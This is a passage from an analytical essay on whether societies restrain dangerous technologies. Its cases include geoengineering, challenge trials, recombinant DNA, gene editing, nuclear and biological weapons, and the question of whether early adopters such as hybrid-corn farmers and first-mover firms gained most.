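### Solar geoengineering

Restraint can also last because it prevents people from finding out whether a technology is safe. Solar geoengineering is the best example. In its most discussed form, aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the planet.

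A second study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* series (2023) estimates that spraying particles into the atmosphere to limit warming would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world $1–10 trillion a year in benefits by mid-century. Indirect costs, such as lower output from solar panels, might add up to $100 billion. Heninger considers the risks much smaller than those of unchecked warming. Most climate scientists oppose the idea. They worry about changes in rainfall and damage to the ozone layer, and a world that relied on the particles would warm quickly if it stopped spraying them. If they are right, the net benefit could be much smaller, or negative.

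Much of the restraint on geoengineering came from scientists themselves. Until 2006, a taboo limited journal publications to one or two papers a year. The Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen then broke it with an article, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than fifty papers a year. Outdoor experiments remained very difficult because funders rarely paid for them and environmental groups campaigned against individual projects. A British team cancelled a test in 2012. Harvard researchers suspended a balloon flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from the Saami, the indigenous people of the region, and gave up the project in 2024. AI Impacts notes that opponents say nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, and that their opposition prevents the experiments that might show it.

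This restraint has also begun to weaken. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that by July 2025 people were increasingly presenting geoengineering as a possible emergency remedy. A British government agency announced about £57 million for research that year, including some small outdoor tests, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. But Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering, and no country has tried it on a scale that would cool the planet.

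Geoengineering is harder than nuclear power to reconcile with the substitutes rule, because it has no substitute at a similar price. Cutting emissions would also limit warming, but it would cost far more. Barnett and colleagues could reply that their rule covers only technologies that give the adopter a quick and overwhelming advantage, whereas a country that cooled the planet would cool it for its rivals too. The costs of warming are also still fairly low compared with what they may become, so governments have not yet faced the strongest temptation to use geoengineering. But neither reply explains why governments have gone without cheap research for decades.

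### Challenge trials for covid vaccines

In the last stage of an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill. In a challenge trial they deliberately expose volunteers to the disease. *The Challenge for Coronavirus Vaccine Testing* (Steuwer 2024) explains that this saves time because researchers don't have to wait for natural infections. Challenge trials also need far fewer people. Researchers have run them for dozens of diseases, including malaria, cholera and flu.

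During the pandemic, 1Day Sooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries willing to take part in a covid human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Nobody infected a volunteer until 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines on the basis of ordinary trials. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that starting earlier could have brought vaccines forward by two months, which it values at $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives for the United States alone. A cruder method, which compares monthly deaths before and after vaccines arrived, gives an estimate of 20,000 lives saved.

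The two-month estimate looks doubtful because it assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, when Pfizer and Moderna began their final trials. But AI Impacts itself says that preparing a challenge trial takes at least eight months, because researchers have to grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose. If they had started in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, they would have finished preparing in September at the earliest. A two-month trial would then have ended in November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced their results anyway. Exposing volunteers directly to people who were already ill would have been faster. AI Impacts thinks this might have saved six months, but Heninger calls the figure very speculative, and the method would have been much more dangerous for the volunteers.

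Ethics committees could block these trials even if a company wanted to run them. Congress had required such committees in 1974, after scandals like the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Committee members get little credit if a trial succeeds, but they are blamed if it harms someone. They do not have to justify a refusal, and nobody can appeal it. AI Impacts thinks a main reason the restraint worked is that the people deciding whether to allow trials would not profit from them.

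The substitutes rule fits this case fairly well, because an ordinary trial gives the same answer a few months later. Governments also found another way to save time, by paying companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Challenge trials remain legal, and researchers still use them for other diseases.

### Who would have kept the gains

AI Impacts' main doubt about its own evidence is that no single actor could have captured most of these gains. It writes in its summary that it is unclear whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. This matters a great deal for the inevitability claim because a benefit that goes to everyone creates none of the competitive pressure Dafoe describes.

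AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain a net $10 billion or so a year from geoengineering, between 0.1% and 1% of the gain to the world. A coastal city could protect itself with sea walls for the same money or less. An oil company might like to keep selling oil in a cooler world, but geoengineering would cost a large part of its annual profit, and its customers might turn against it.

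The case study says Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by selling vaccines two months earlier. AI Impacts was less sure in its later summary, because demand was not changing quickly. A company that started selling two months earlier might just have finished two months earlier. Any gain to the company would have been tiny compared with the trillions at stake for the public.

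Nuclear power is different, I think, because a national government is responsible for most of the people who breathe the air and pay the electricity bills. Germany's government could not capture the benefit to the world's climate, but the Germans who died from air pollution were its own citizens. AI Impacts similarly notes that governments already spend a lot on public health and subsidies for solar power, which suggests they have some incentive to create such benefits. The German case is therefore better evidence that a society can knowingly accept losses to avoid a technology. It is still weak evidence about what happens when refusing a technology would leave a country vulnerable to a rival.

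### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists in the 1970s had just learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. They had a more personal reason to go ahead, since whoever did the next experiment first would get the credit. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease, for example by giving genes from a tumour virus to bacteria that live in the human gut.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. They could not legally enforce this, but almost all scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards, though a few kinds of experiment remained off limits. Riskier experiments required more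 secure laboratories, and some had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into formal rules in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

The general pause lasted about seven months. In 1978 scientists working with the new company Genentech made human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it in 1982. Laboratories and drug companies now use recombinant DNA routinely.

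Researchers had no substitute for the technique, so the rule of Barnett and colleagues predicts that a ban would not have lasted. That may be right, but nobody at Asilomar was attempting a permanent ban. The moratorium ended because its organisers had agreed on safeguards, not because someone cheated. It shows that competing scientists can stop for a while without a treaty, at least when they are few, know each other and might be the first people infected by anything that escapes. Scientists can also keep a promise to pause more easily when the pause will be short.

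### Cloning and gene editing in humans

The restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it. American scientists made cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, and Chinese scientists announced the birth of two cloned monkeys in 2018. Companies sell cloned dogs, cats and horses. Yet thirty years after Dolly, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human has been born.

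Barnett and colleagues argue that the benefits of cloning take too long to arrive. This explains why a state hoping to raise a generation of gifted workers would not use it, but it works less well for parents who want a child, since they would have one within a year. A better explanation is that almost all of these parents have an alternative, such as in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or donated sperm or eggs. Cloning is also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and no respectable clinic would accept a similar failure rate in people. Cloning therefore fits the substitutes rule better than Barnett and colleagues suggest, but it is a weak test of restraint because few people want it.

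More people might want heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit. Chinese researchers first reported editing human embryos in 2015, using embryos that could not develop into babies. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019. Scientists around the world condemned the work, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

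His case shows that a norm can survive when one determined scientist breaks it. He worked largely in secret, and no rush of imitators followed. He also offered the families little, because clinics can already wash the sperm of fathers with HIV to prevent them from infecting a child at conception. For inherited diseases, most couples can use IVF and choose an embryo without the harmful gene. Editing would be the only option for the few couples whose embryos would all carry the disease.

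Screening is a much poorer substitute for editing when parents want more than to avoid disease, because it can only choose among the embryos a couple happens to produce, whereas editing could in principle add many desirable genes at once. Commercial pressure will probably build around this use. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI to study heritable editing, and another company, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar plans. Both said they would begin with laboratory research into safety. In the same year, three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Since the end of 2015, a clause in US spending law has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that use edited embryos, so a company may look for a more permissive country.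 The restraint has lasted about eleven years, but editing was too unreliable in that time to be worth much to most parents, and restraint will be harder to maintain if editing becomes safe.

Scientists are trying to stop mirror bacteria before anyone has built one. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the opposite handedness to natural ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to build such cells, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They asked researchers not to make them and funders not to pay for the work unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought building one would take at least a decade, so researchers give up little by holding off for now. The most obvious benefit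 also has a substitute, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for drugs without a mirror organism. The substitutes rule therefore predicts that this restraint could last, but it is too early to learn much from the case.

The table compares the cases as they stood in 2026.

| Technology | Invented? | Used? | Duration of restraint | Substitute available? | Gain the adopter could capture |
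|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Italy | Yes | Not since 1990, except as imported electricity | 36 years so far | Yes: fossil fuels and imports | Moderate, for the country |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Yes | Not since 2023 | No new reactors begun since 1982 | Yes, but coal causes more deaths | Moderate, for the country |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Yes | Yes, with very few new reactors | More than 40 years | Yes, especially gas | Small compared with gas |
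| Solar geoengineering | In outline | No | About 50 years since scientists proposed it | None at a similar cost | At most about 1% of the world's gain |
| Covid challenge trials | Yes | Too late for the first vaccines | About a year | Yes: ordinary trials | Perhaps billions of dollars, out of trillions |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes, under rules | About 7 months for most work | None for research | Large |
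| Human cloning | In animals and human embryos | No known births | About 30 years | Yes, for nearly all parents | Small |
| Heritable gene editing | Yes, but unreliable | Three known children | About 11 years, with one known breach | Yes for most inherited disease, less so for enhancement | Small now, possibly large later |
| Mirror bacteria | No | No | Since December 2024 | Yes, for mirror-image drugs | Unclear |

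## Have decisive weapons been given up?

Weapons are the hardest test of restraint, because rivalry is strongest and good substitutes are rare. A country that gives up a decisive weapon may lose a war, a more serious risk than the higher electricity prices that may follow from giving up nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues' main example of failed restraint is nuclear weapons. People who think restraint is possible have often preferred an older example, from Japan.

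### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made this example famous in his short book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In his account, the Japanese took up firearms after Portuguese travellers brought them in 1543. They were soon making large numbers of guns and improving the design, for instance with a cover that let soldiers fire in the rain. By 1575 the gun had beaten the sword in battle. Yet after 1637, Perrin wrote, the Japanese turned away from guns for more than two hundred years, until Commodore Perry arrived. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

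Reviewers liked Perrin's story, but not all of them accepted its lessons. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, thought Perrin told it well but could not see how it proved Perrin's claim that a prosperous and civilised society can do without economic growth. Historians of Japan later rejected much of the story itself. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their work, most of which has appeared only in Japanese.

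In 1588, Japan's ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, including firearms. In practice his officials mostly wanted swords, because a pair of swords marked a man as a warrior and Hideyoshi wanted to separate warriors from everyone else. Villagers kept guns to shoot the boar and deer that ate their crops. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, the number of guns they owned rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641, when, according to Perrin, guns were disappearing. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200.

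The aftermath of the Amakusa uprising of 1637–8 is even harder to reconcile with Perrin's account. About 14,000 villagers had fought their lords, and one of the lords confiscated 324 guns from the few rebels who survived. The government then replaced him, and in 1639 the new lord gave the guns back.

The Tokugawa shoguns did restrict the manufacture of guns. From 1607 they brought the main gunsmiths under central control and required official permission for each order. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653, but no more than about 500 a year by 1700. Guards on the roads to Edo, the shogun's capital, searched travellers for smuggled firearms. The Japanese knew about flintlocks, which European armies adopted in the seventeenth century, but continued to use the older matchlock. Even so, the country may have had 150,000 to 200,000 guns, and warriors still studied marksmanship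 as a martial art.

People also limited how they used the guns they had. Enomoto describes an informal understanding that lords and villagers would not shoot at each other. Villagers sometimes took guns to protests, but fired them only as signals. Lords held back partly because the central government punished those who didn't, but mainly because they feared that villagers would no longer accept their rule.

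So Perrin was wrong to say that the Japanese gave up the gun, and Maas's list of restrained technologies repeats the mistake by referring to a 250-year ban. Perrin was closer to the truth about innovation, which largely stopped. Historians disagree about why. Some say that peace left little use for better guns. The historian Alexander Astroth, quoted in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021), argues instead that the shogunate deliberately ended gun-making and innovation.

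Both explanations are probably right, because the policy and the peace supported each other. The shoguns had won a civil war and ruled over some 260 lords, many of them former enemies. Limiting the supply of guns made it harder for those lords to rebel, and while the peace held, nobody needed better guns. The sea also kept foreign armies away. The shoguns therefore gave up little by limiting guns, and doing so helped keep them in power.

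The Japanese case has limited bearing on rival states today because the shogun had a kind of power over the lords that nobody has over the United States, Russia and China. He could search the roads, hold the lords' families hostage in Edo and punish any lord who armed himself. Once Perry had shown that foreigners could attack, Japanese lords hurried to buy modern rifles, and both sides used them in the civil war that ended the shogunate's hold on the country in 1868–9. As Dafoe's theory predicts, the restraint ended when a stronger rival appeared. It had still lasted about two centuries, much longer than any government plans for.

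### How many countries could have built the bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, less than seven years after German chemists split the uranium atom. By 1963 the Soviet Union, Britain and France had also tested one. In March of that year President John F. Kennedy said that unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face as many as twenty-five.

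Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, as China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the original four. Robichaud (2023), in *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, argues that this outcome was "hardly inevitable". In the excerpt on the history website Bunk, he writes that after India's first test in 1974, the US Central Intelligence Agency judged that ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory, although they had not built them and Moscow still controlled the launch codes.

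How impressive this record is depends on which countries we count as having had a choice. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired weapons they could deliver. (Another published summary of the paper gives 16 instead of 17.) By 2012, 31 countries had also built a plant that could enrich uranium or extract plutonium, the hardest step in making a bomb. The two groups of 31 differ, since the Netherlands, for example, enriches uranium for power stations but is not known to have sought a bomb.

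| Countries that... | Number | Share that acquired nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Built at least a research reactor | 69 | 14% |
| Built a plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium | 31 | 32% |
| Explored a weapons programme | 31 | 32% |
| Launched a weapons programme | 16 or 17 | About 60% |

Counting every country with a research reactor exaggerates restraint, because Jamaica had one and could not have built a bomb. Counting only countries that launched a programme understates it, because that leaves out those that could have started one and chose not to. The middle rows are the most useful, and they suggest that about two-thirds of the countries that had the key technology, or had seriously considered a bomb, ended up without one.

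Not all of these countries made a free choice. Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and UN inspectors dismantled what remained of Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Other countries had little reason to want a bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

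The best evidence of restraint comes from countries that had a serious enemy and the means to build a nuclear bomb. Sweden, which was close to the Soviet Union and belonged to no alliance, worked on a bomb after the Second World War and gave up in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan began secret programmes and stopped under American pressure. South Korea still has no bomb, even though North Korea tested one in 2006.

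### What kept the number down

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, was a bargain between countries with the bomb and countries without it. Countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and in return could get help with peaceful nuclear technology. RealClearWorld's *If Iran Gets the Bomb* (2013) puts the membership at 190 countries, but India, Israel and Pakistan never signed and North Korea withdrew.

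The treaty's own effect is hard to measure, because a government that doesn't want a bomb loses little by signing. Four of the five countries that have acquired nuclear weapons since 1970, or were close to acquiring them then, were outside the treaty when they built them.

The exception was North Korea, which joined in 1985, worked on a bomb while it was a member and announced its withdrawal in 2003. But the treaty made it harder for members to build a bomb, because they had to break a promise and hide the work from inspectors. It also gave members some assurance that their neighbours had made the same promise, which matters in an assurance game.

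Security guarantees reduced the motive to build nuclear weapons, because a country that trusts a nuclear-armed ally to defend it has less need of its own bomb, as West Germany and Japan found during the Cold War. Gartzke and Kroenig report that a 2014 statistical study by Bleek and Lorber supports this. The protector could also threaten to withdraw its guarantee. When South Korea was working on a bomb in the 1970s, the United States could warn that it would reconsider the alliance.

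An ally's protection is a substitute for a bomb, so Barnett and colleagues could argue that these cases fit their rule. But governments created this substitute on purpose, as they did with solar power. The protected countries can also do without nuclear weapons only because their protector keeps its own.

Export controls mostly delayed the spread of nuclear weapons. India had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporting countries responded with rules for selling nuclear equipment. The rules made a weapons programme slower and more expensive, but they did not stop Pakistan. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He took the centrifuge designs to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

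Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. Before 1991 they mostly visited sites governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the work they inspected. The agency later gained wider powers in countries that accepted them. Inspection can't physically stop a government determined to build a bomb, but it can give other countries time to respond.

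*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that although a nuclear energy programme gives a country more of the skills it needs for a bomb, it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. But Gartzke and Kroenig cite a 2014 study by Brown and Kaplow, which found that the IAEA's technical assistance makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Both findings could be true, because technical assistance includes much besides power stations, but they show how uncertain the effect of any single measure is.

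The first of these studies also suggests that the old fear of proliferation helped prevent it, because governments that expected nuclear energy to spread the bomb took steps to stop that happening. Kennedy's forecast may have had the same effect. He gave it as a warning of what would happen if negotiations failed, so the smaller number of nuclear-armed states today doesn't show that he was wrong about the pressure to build the bomb.

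### Why the arsenals shrank but did not disappear

Persuading countries not to build nuclear weapons has proved easier than persuading them to give them up. The best chance to prevent an arms race came in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. Neither side would yield, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

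The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to limit their nuclear weapons. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 today. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) traces the agreements from START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, to New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning long-range weapons ready for use, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year.

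Limits are easier to verify than abolition. Suppose each side may keep 1,500 warheads and one side secretly keeps 20 more. The extra 1% or so makes no military difference. If both sides have agreed to keep none, the same 20 warheads give the cheat a nuclear monopoly. An inspection system that might miss 20 warheads is therefore good enough to verify the limit but not the ban. Governments can also cut large arsenals without feeling less safe, because many of the weapons add little to deterrence, but they think their survival depends on the last few.

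South Africa could give up its few nuclear weapons because the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the white minority government expected to lose power. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in return for assurances from Russia and other countries that they would respect its borders. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022, which has probably made other countries more cautious about giving up such weapons.

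Even New START's limits have now lapsed. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023 but promised to keep to its main limits, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but apparently did not respond before the deadline.

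New START expired on 5 February 2026. *After New START* (2026) notes that this left the United States and Russia without legally binding limits on their strategic forces for the first time since the early 1970s. Trump wrote that day that he wanted a new and better treaty instead of an extension, but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) notes that he had talked about such negotiations since 2019 without following through. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* describes reports that the two sides would keep talking as somewhat reassuring, but says both seemed ready to deploy more weapons.

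On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them," Trump said at the summit. He wants a treaty that includes China. Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda* that China has a little over 600 warheads and insists that the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 each, make deep cuts before it accepts any limits.

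### Biological weapons

In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. It had worked on them since the Second World War and had stocks of several pathogens and toxins ready for military use. On 25 November President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins three months later, and the army had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

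Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were worth having. Germs take days to make people ill, and the weather can destroy them or blow them back towards the attacker. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheaper than nuclear ones, so by developing them the United States risked showing poorer countries how to threaten it. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had made this last argument to the government for years.

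The biological weapons that the United States gave up probably worked. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a single aircraft could infect people across a very large area. But the weapons added little to what the country already had.

Other governments then agreed to a ban. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it did not set up inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

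The Soviet Union signed the convention and helped to administer it, but broke it on a huge scale. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that worked on weapons alongside the military's institutes. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and built factories that could produce anthrax by the tonne.

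Other countries had a strong clue in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but some Western scientists, including Meselson, found the official story plausible. Nobody could settle the matter without visiting. When Meselson's team got access in the 1990s, they mapped the victims' movements and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had already described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

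A treaty without inspection thus failed to stop one of its main sponsors for almost twenty years. Inspection might not have been enough either. A country needs large and unusual plants to make material for a nuclear bomb, but it can grow anthrax in the same kind of tank that a vaccine factory uses, and it can destroy the evidence quickly. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections partly because it thought that they would miss cheats while exposing companies' secrets. (Whether AI development is more like a uranium plant or a vaccine factory matters a great deal for any agreement to limit it.)

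Inspections can also reassure a country that its rival is honest. Ken Alibek, another leading Biopreparat scientist, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991. If Soviet leaders shared his original assumption, regular visits in the 1970s might have weakened their reason to cheat. But they may have wanted the weapons anyway, and we can't tell from Alibek's account.

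The case also complicates the idea that states give up only weapons of little military value. The two superpowers had similar nuclear arsenals, yet one decided that biological weapons were unnecessary and the other spent heavily on them. Military value therefore depended partly on judgement, and anyone who uses it to predict restraint has to specify whose judgement they mean.

Finally, the United States seems to have lost nothing by ending its biological weapons program while the Soviet Union secretly continued its own. So far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used these weapons in a war, and it could hardly threaten anyone with an arsenal it kept secret. This is an exception to the rule that a state must match its rival or suffer for it. But the United States had nuclear weapons to fall back on if it was wrong about Soviet intentions, and a country without them would have taken a much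 greater risk.

### Did restraint fail or succeed?

The nuclear record supports two opposite conclusions, that restraint failed and that it worked. The evidence that it failed is that people built the bomb almost as soon as they could, four countries followed the United States within twenty years, and no treaty has since led any of the major powers to disarm.

This reading supports the weak form of the inevitability claim and, less securely, the part of the strong form about timing. The first bomb came quickly because the United States was at war, feared a German bomb and was willing to spend about $2 billion. Japan also looked into atomic weapons during the war and, like Germany, never came close. Without the war the bomb might have taken many more years, but we can't tell how many from a single case.

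The other reading is that restraint succeeded, because most countries that could have built a nuclear bomb did not. Nobody has used one in war since August 1945 either, although nuclear states use their arsenals every day to deter each other. This record contradicts the strong form's claim about wide use. Treaties, alliances, threats and sometimes bombing raids affected which countries got the weapon. But this reading is compatible with the weak form, and it gives no reason to think that governments could have prevented the first bomb.

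A narrower version of the claim fits the evidence better than either: a capable country will build the bomb if it faces a dangerous enemy and has no ally it trusts to protect it. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all fit fairly well, and so does the restraint of Germany, Japan and South Korea. Britain and France fit less well, since they had American protection but built bombs anyway, partly for prestige and partly because they doubted the protection would last. Sweden doesn't fit neatly either, though its leaders may have expected the United States to help in a war. If the narrower claim is right, competitive pressure is real, but governments can change how strongly other countries feel it.

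The second reading is less reassuring if a few owners are enough to do the harm. A war between the United States and Russia could kill hundreds of millions of people even if no other country had a bomb, so keeping the number of nuclear states at nine has not removed the worst danger. But it has reduced the number of ways a nuclear war could start. Nine nuclear states form 36 possible pairs of opponents, while the twenty-five that Kennedy feared would have formed 300.

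## Did early adopters gain the most in past transitions?

The United States built the first atomic bomb and was the only country to have one for four years. It has been very powerful ever since, but it already had the world's largest economy in 1945, so its later power is weak evidence of what it gained by being first. Much of the evidence for the early-adopter claim has this weakness, because early adopters are often richer or better run to begin with. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem in studies of farmers, firms and countries.

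### Hybrid corn

Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, and in the 1930s it yielded roughly 15–20% more than ordinary corn. The economist Zvi Griliches traces the idea to 1908 in his 1957 dissertation, *Hybrid Corn*. At first the seed was too expensive to sell because the weak inbred plants it grew on produced so little. In 1918 Donald Jones, of an experiment station in Connecticut, proposed crossing two hybrids with each other, which made the seed cheap enough to sell.

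Hybrid corn seed left the experimental stage around 1927, and a little over ten years later almost every farmer in Iowa used it, according to Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*. Gross set out to interview 300 farmers around the towns of Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. Ryan and Gross reported in 1943 that farmers usually heard about the seed from salesmen, but that neighbours persuaded them to try it. The early adopters tended to be younger, with more schooling and larger farms.

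They were also cautious, and many planted a small plot before committing the whole farm. An Iowa extension report, *How Farm People Accept New Ideas* (1955), puts the average time between hearing of hybrid corn and adopting it at seven years. Ryan and Gross recorded when each farmer adopted but did not follow the farmers' incomes afterwards, so their study does not show whether adopting early made anyone richer.

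Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, compared states and districts instead of neighbours. In almost every area, the share of corn land planted with hybrids followed an S-shaped curve, which he described with the formula K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt))). Here t is time in years, and K is the share at which adoption levels off. The slope, b, measures how fast farmers switched, and a determines how early the curve starts. Going from 10% to 90% of K takes about 4.4/b years. That is a little over four years if b is 1, roughly the value for Iowa, and almost nine if b is 0.5.

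Griliches found that profit explained much of the variation in when farmers began adopting hybrid corn, how fast it spread, and how many eventually switched. Farmers switched faster, and in greater numbers, where hybrids raised profits most. The starting date depended mainly on suppliers. A hybrid bred for Iowa does badly in Alabama, and breeders and seed companies worked first on the areas where they expected to sell the most seed. An Alabama farmer who adopted ten years after an Iowan may have had nothing suitable to buy earlier.

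Rural sociologists objected that profit could not explain why two neighbours with similar land and the same seed dealer adopted years apart. Profit does seem to explain a lot of the difference in adoption between Iowa and Alabama, but schooling, farm size and contacts seem to explain more of the differences among Iowa farmers.

Waiting may also have been sensible. The economic historian Richard Sutch argued that the early hybrids were not clearly worth their price until the droughts of 1934 and 1936, when they survived much better than ordinary corn. If he is right, a farmer who waited until 1936 lost little and may have saved money on seed.

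It is harder to say who kept the gains. In 1958 Griliches estimated that by the mid-1950s every dollar that had been spent on hybrid-corn research was returning about seven dollars a year. That was the benefit to the whole country, and he did not work out how farmers, landowners and buyers divided it. In Cochrane's treadmill model, the gains pass from farmers to buyers as output rises and the price falls. Government price supports, which began in 1933, probably slowed this. Landowners could also raise the rent on fields that had become more productive.

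Some of the seed companies did very well. Henry A. Wallace founded one of the earliest, later called Pioneer Hi-Bred, in 1926, and DuPont bought it in two stages in the late 1990s for more than $9 billion. The company had two advantages that no corn farmer had. Rivals could not easily copy its hybrids without the parent lines, which it kept to itself, and farmers had to buy new seed each year because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less. Being early helped the company more than it could help its customers, who could all buy the same seed.

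### Firms that were first to market

Pioneer Hi-Bred is a success story, though, and such stories are a poor guide to how first movers usually fare. For years the main evidence came from PIMS, a database in which companies described their own businesses. Firms that called themselves pioneers had an average market share of about 29%, well above that of later entrants.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, found two serious faults in these data. The database included only businesses that still existed, so it left out every pioneer that had failed. It also relied on what employees said about their own company's past, and 52% of the businesses claimed to have been pioneers, including some that competed in the same market. People in a successful firm may come to believe that it was first, especially if the real pioneer has disappeared.

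Golder and Tellis worked from old articles and books, written where possible when each product was new. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a category, and a failure as a brand no longer sold in that category. They covered 50 categories, mostly consumer goods, and could identify the pioneer in 36. They also recorded the "early leader", the brand with the largest market share when the category's sales began to grow quickly.

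| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |
| Average time of entry | First | 13 years after the pioneer |

Leaving out pioneers that failed accounts for about half of the difference between this 10% and the earlier figure. The 19 surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%, but the other 17 had failed and had no share, which brings the average for all 36 down to 10%. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mostly to firms that had been wrongly counted as pioneers.

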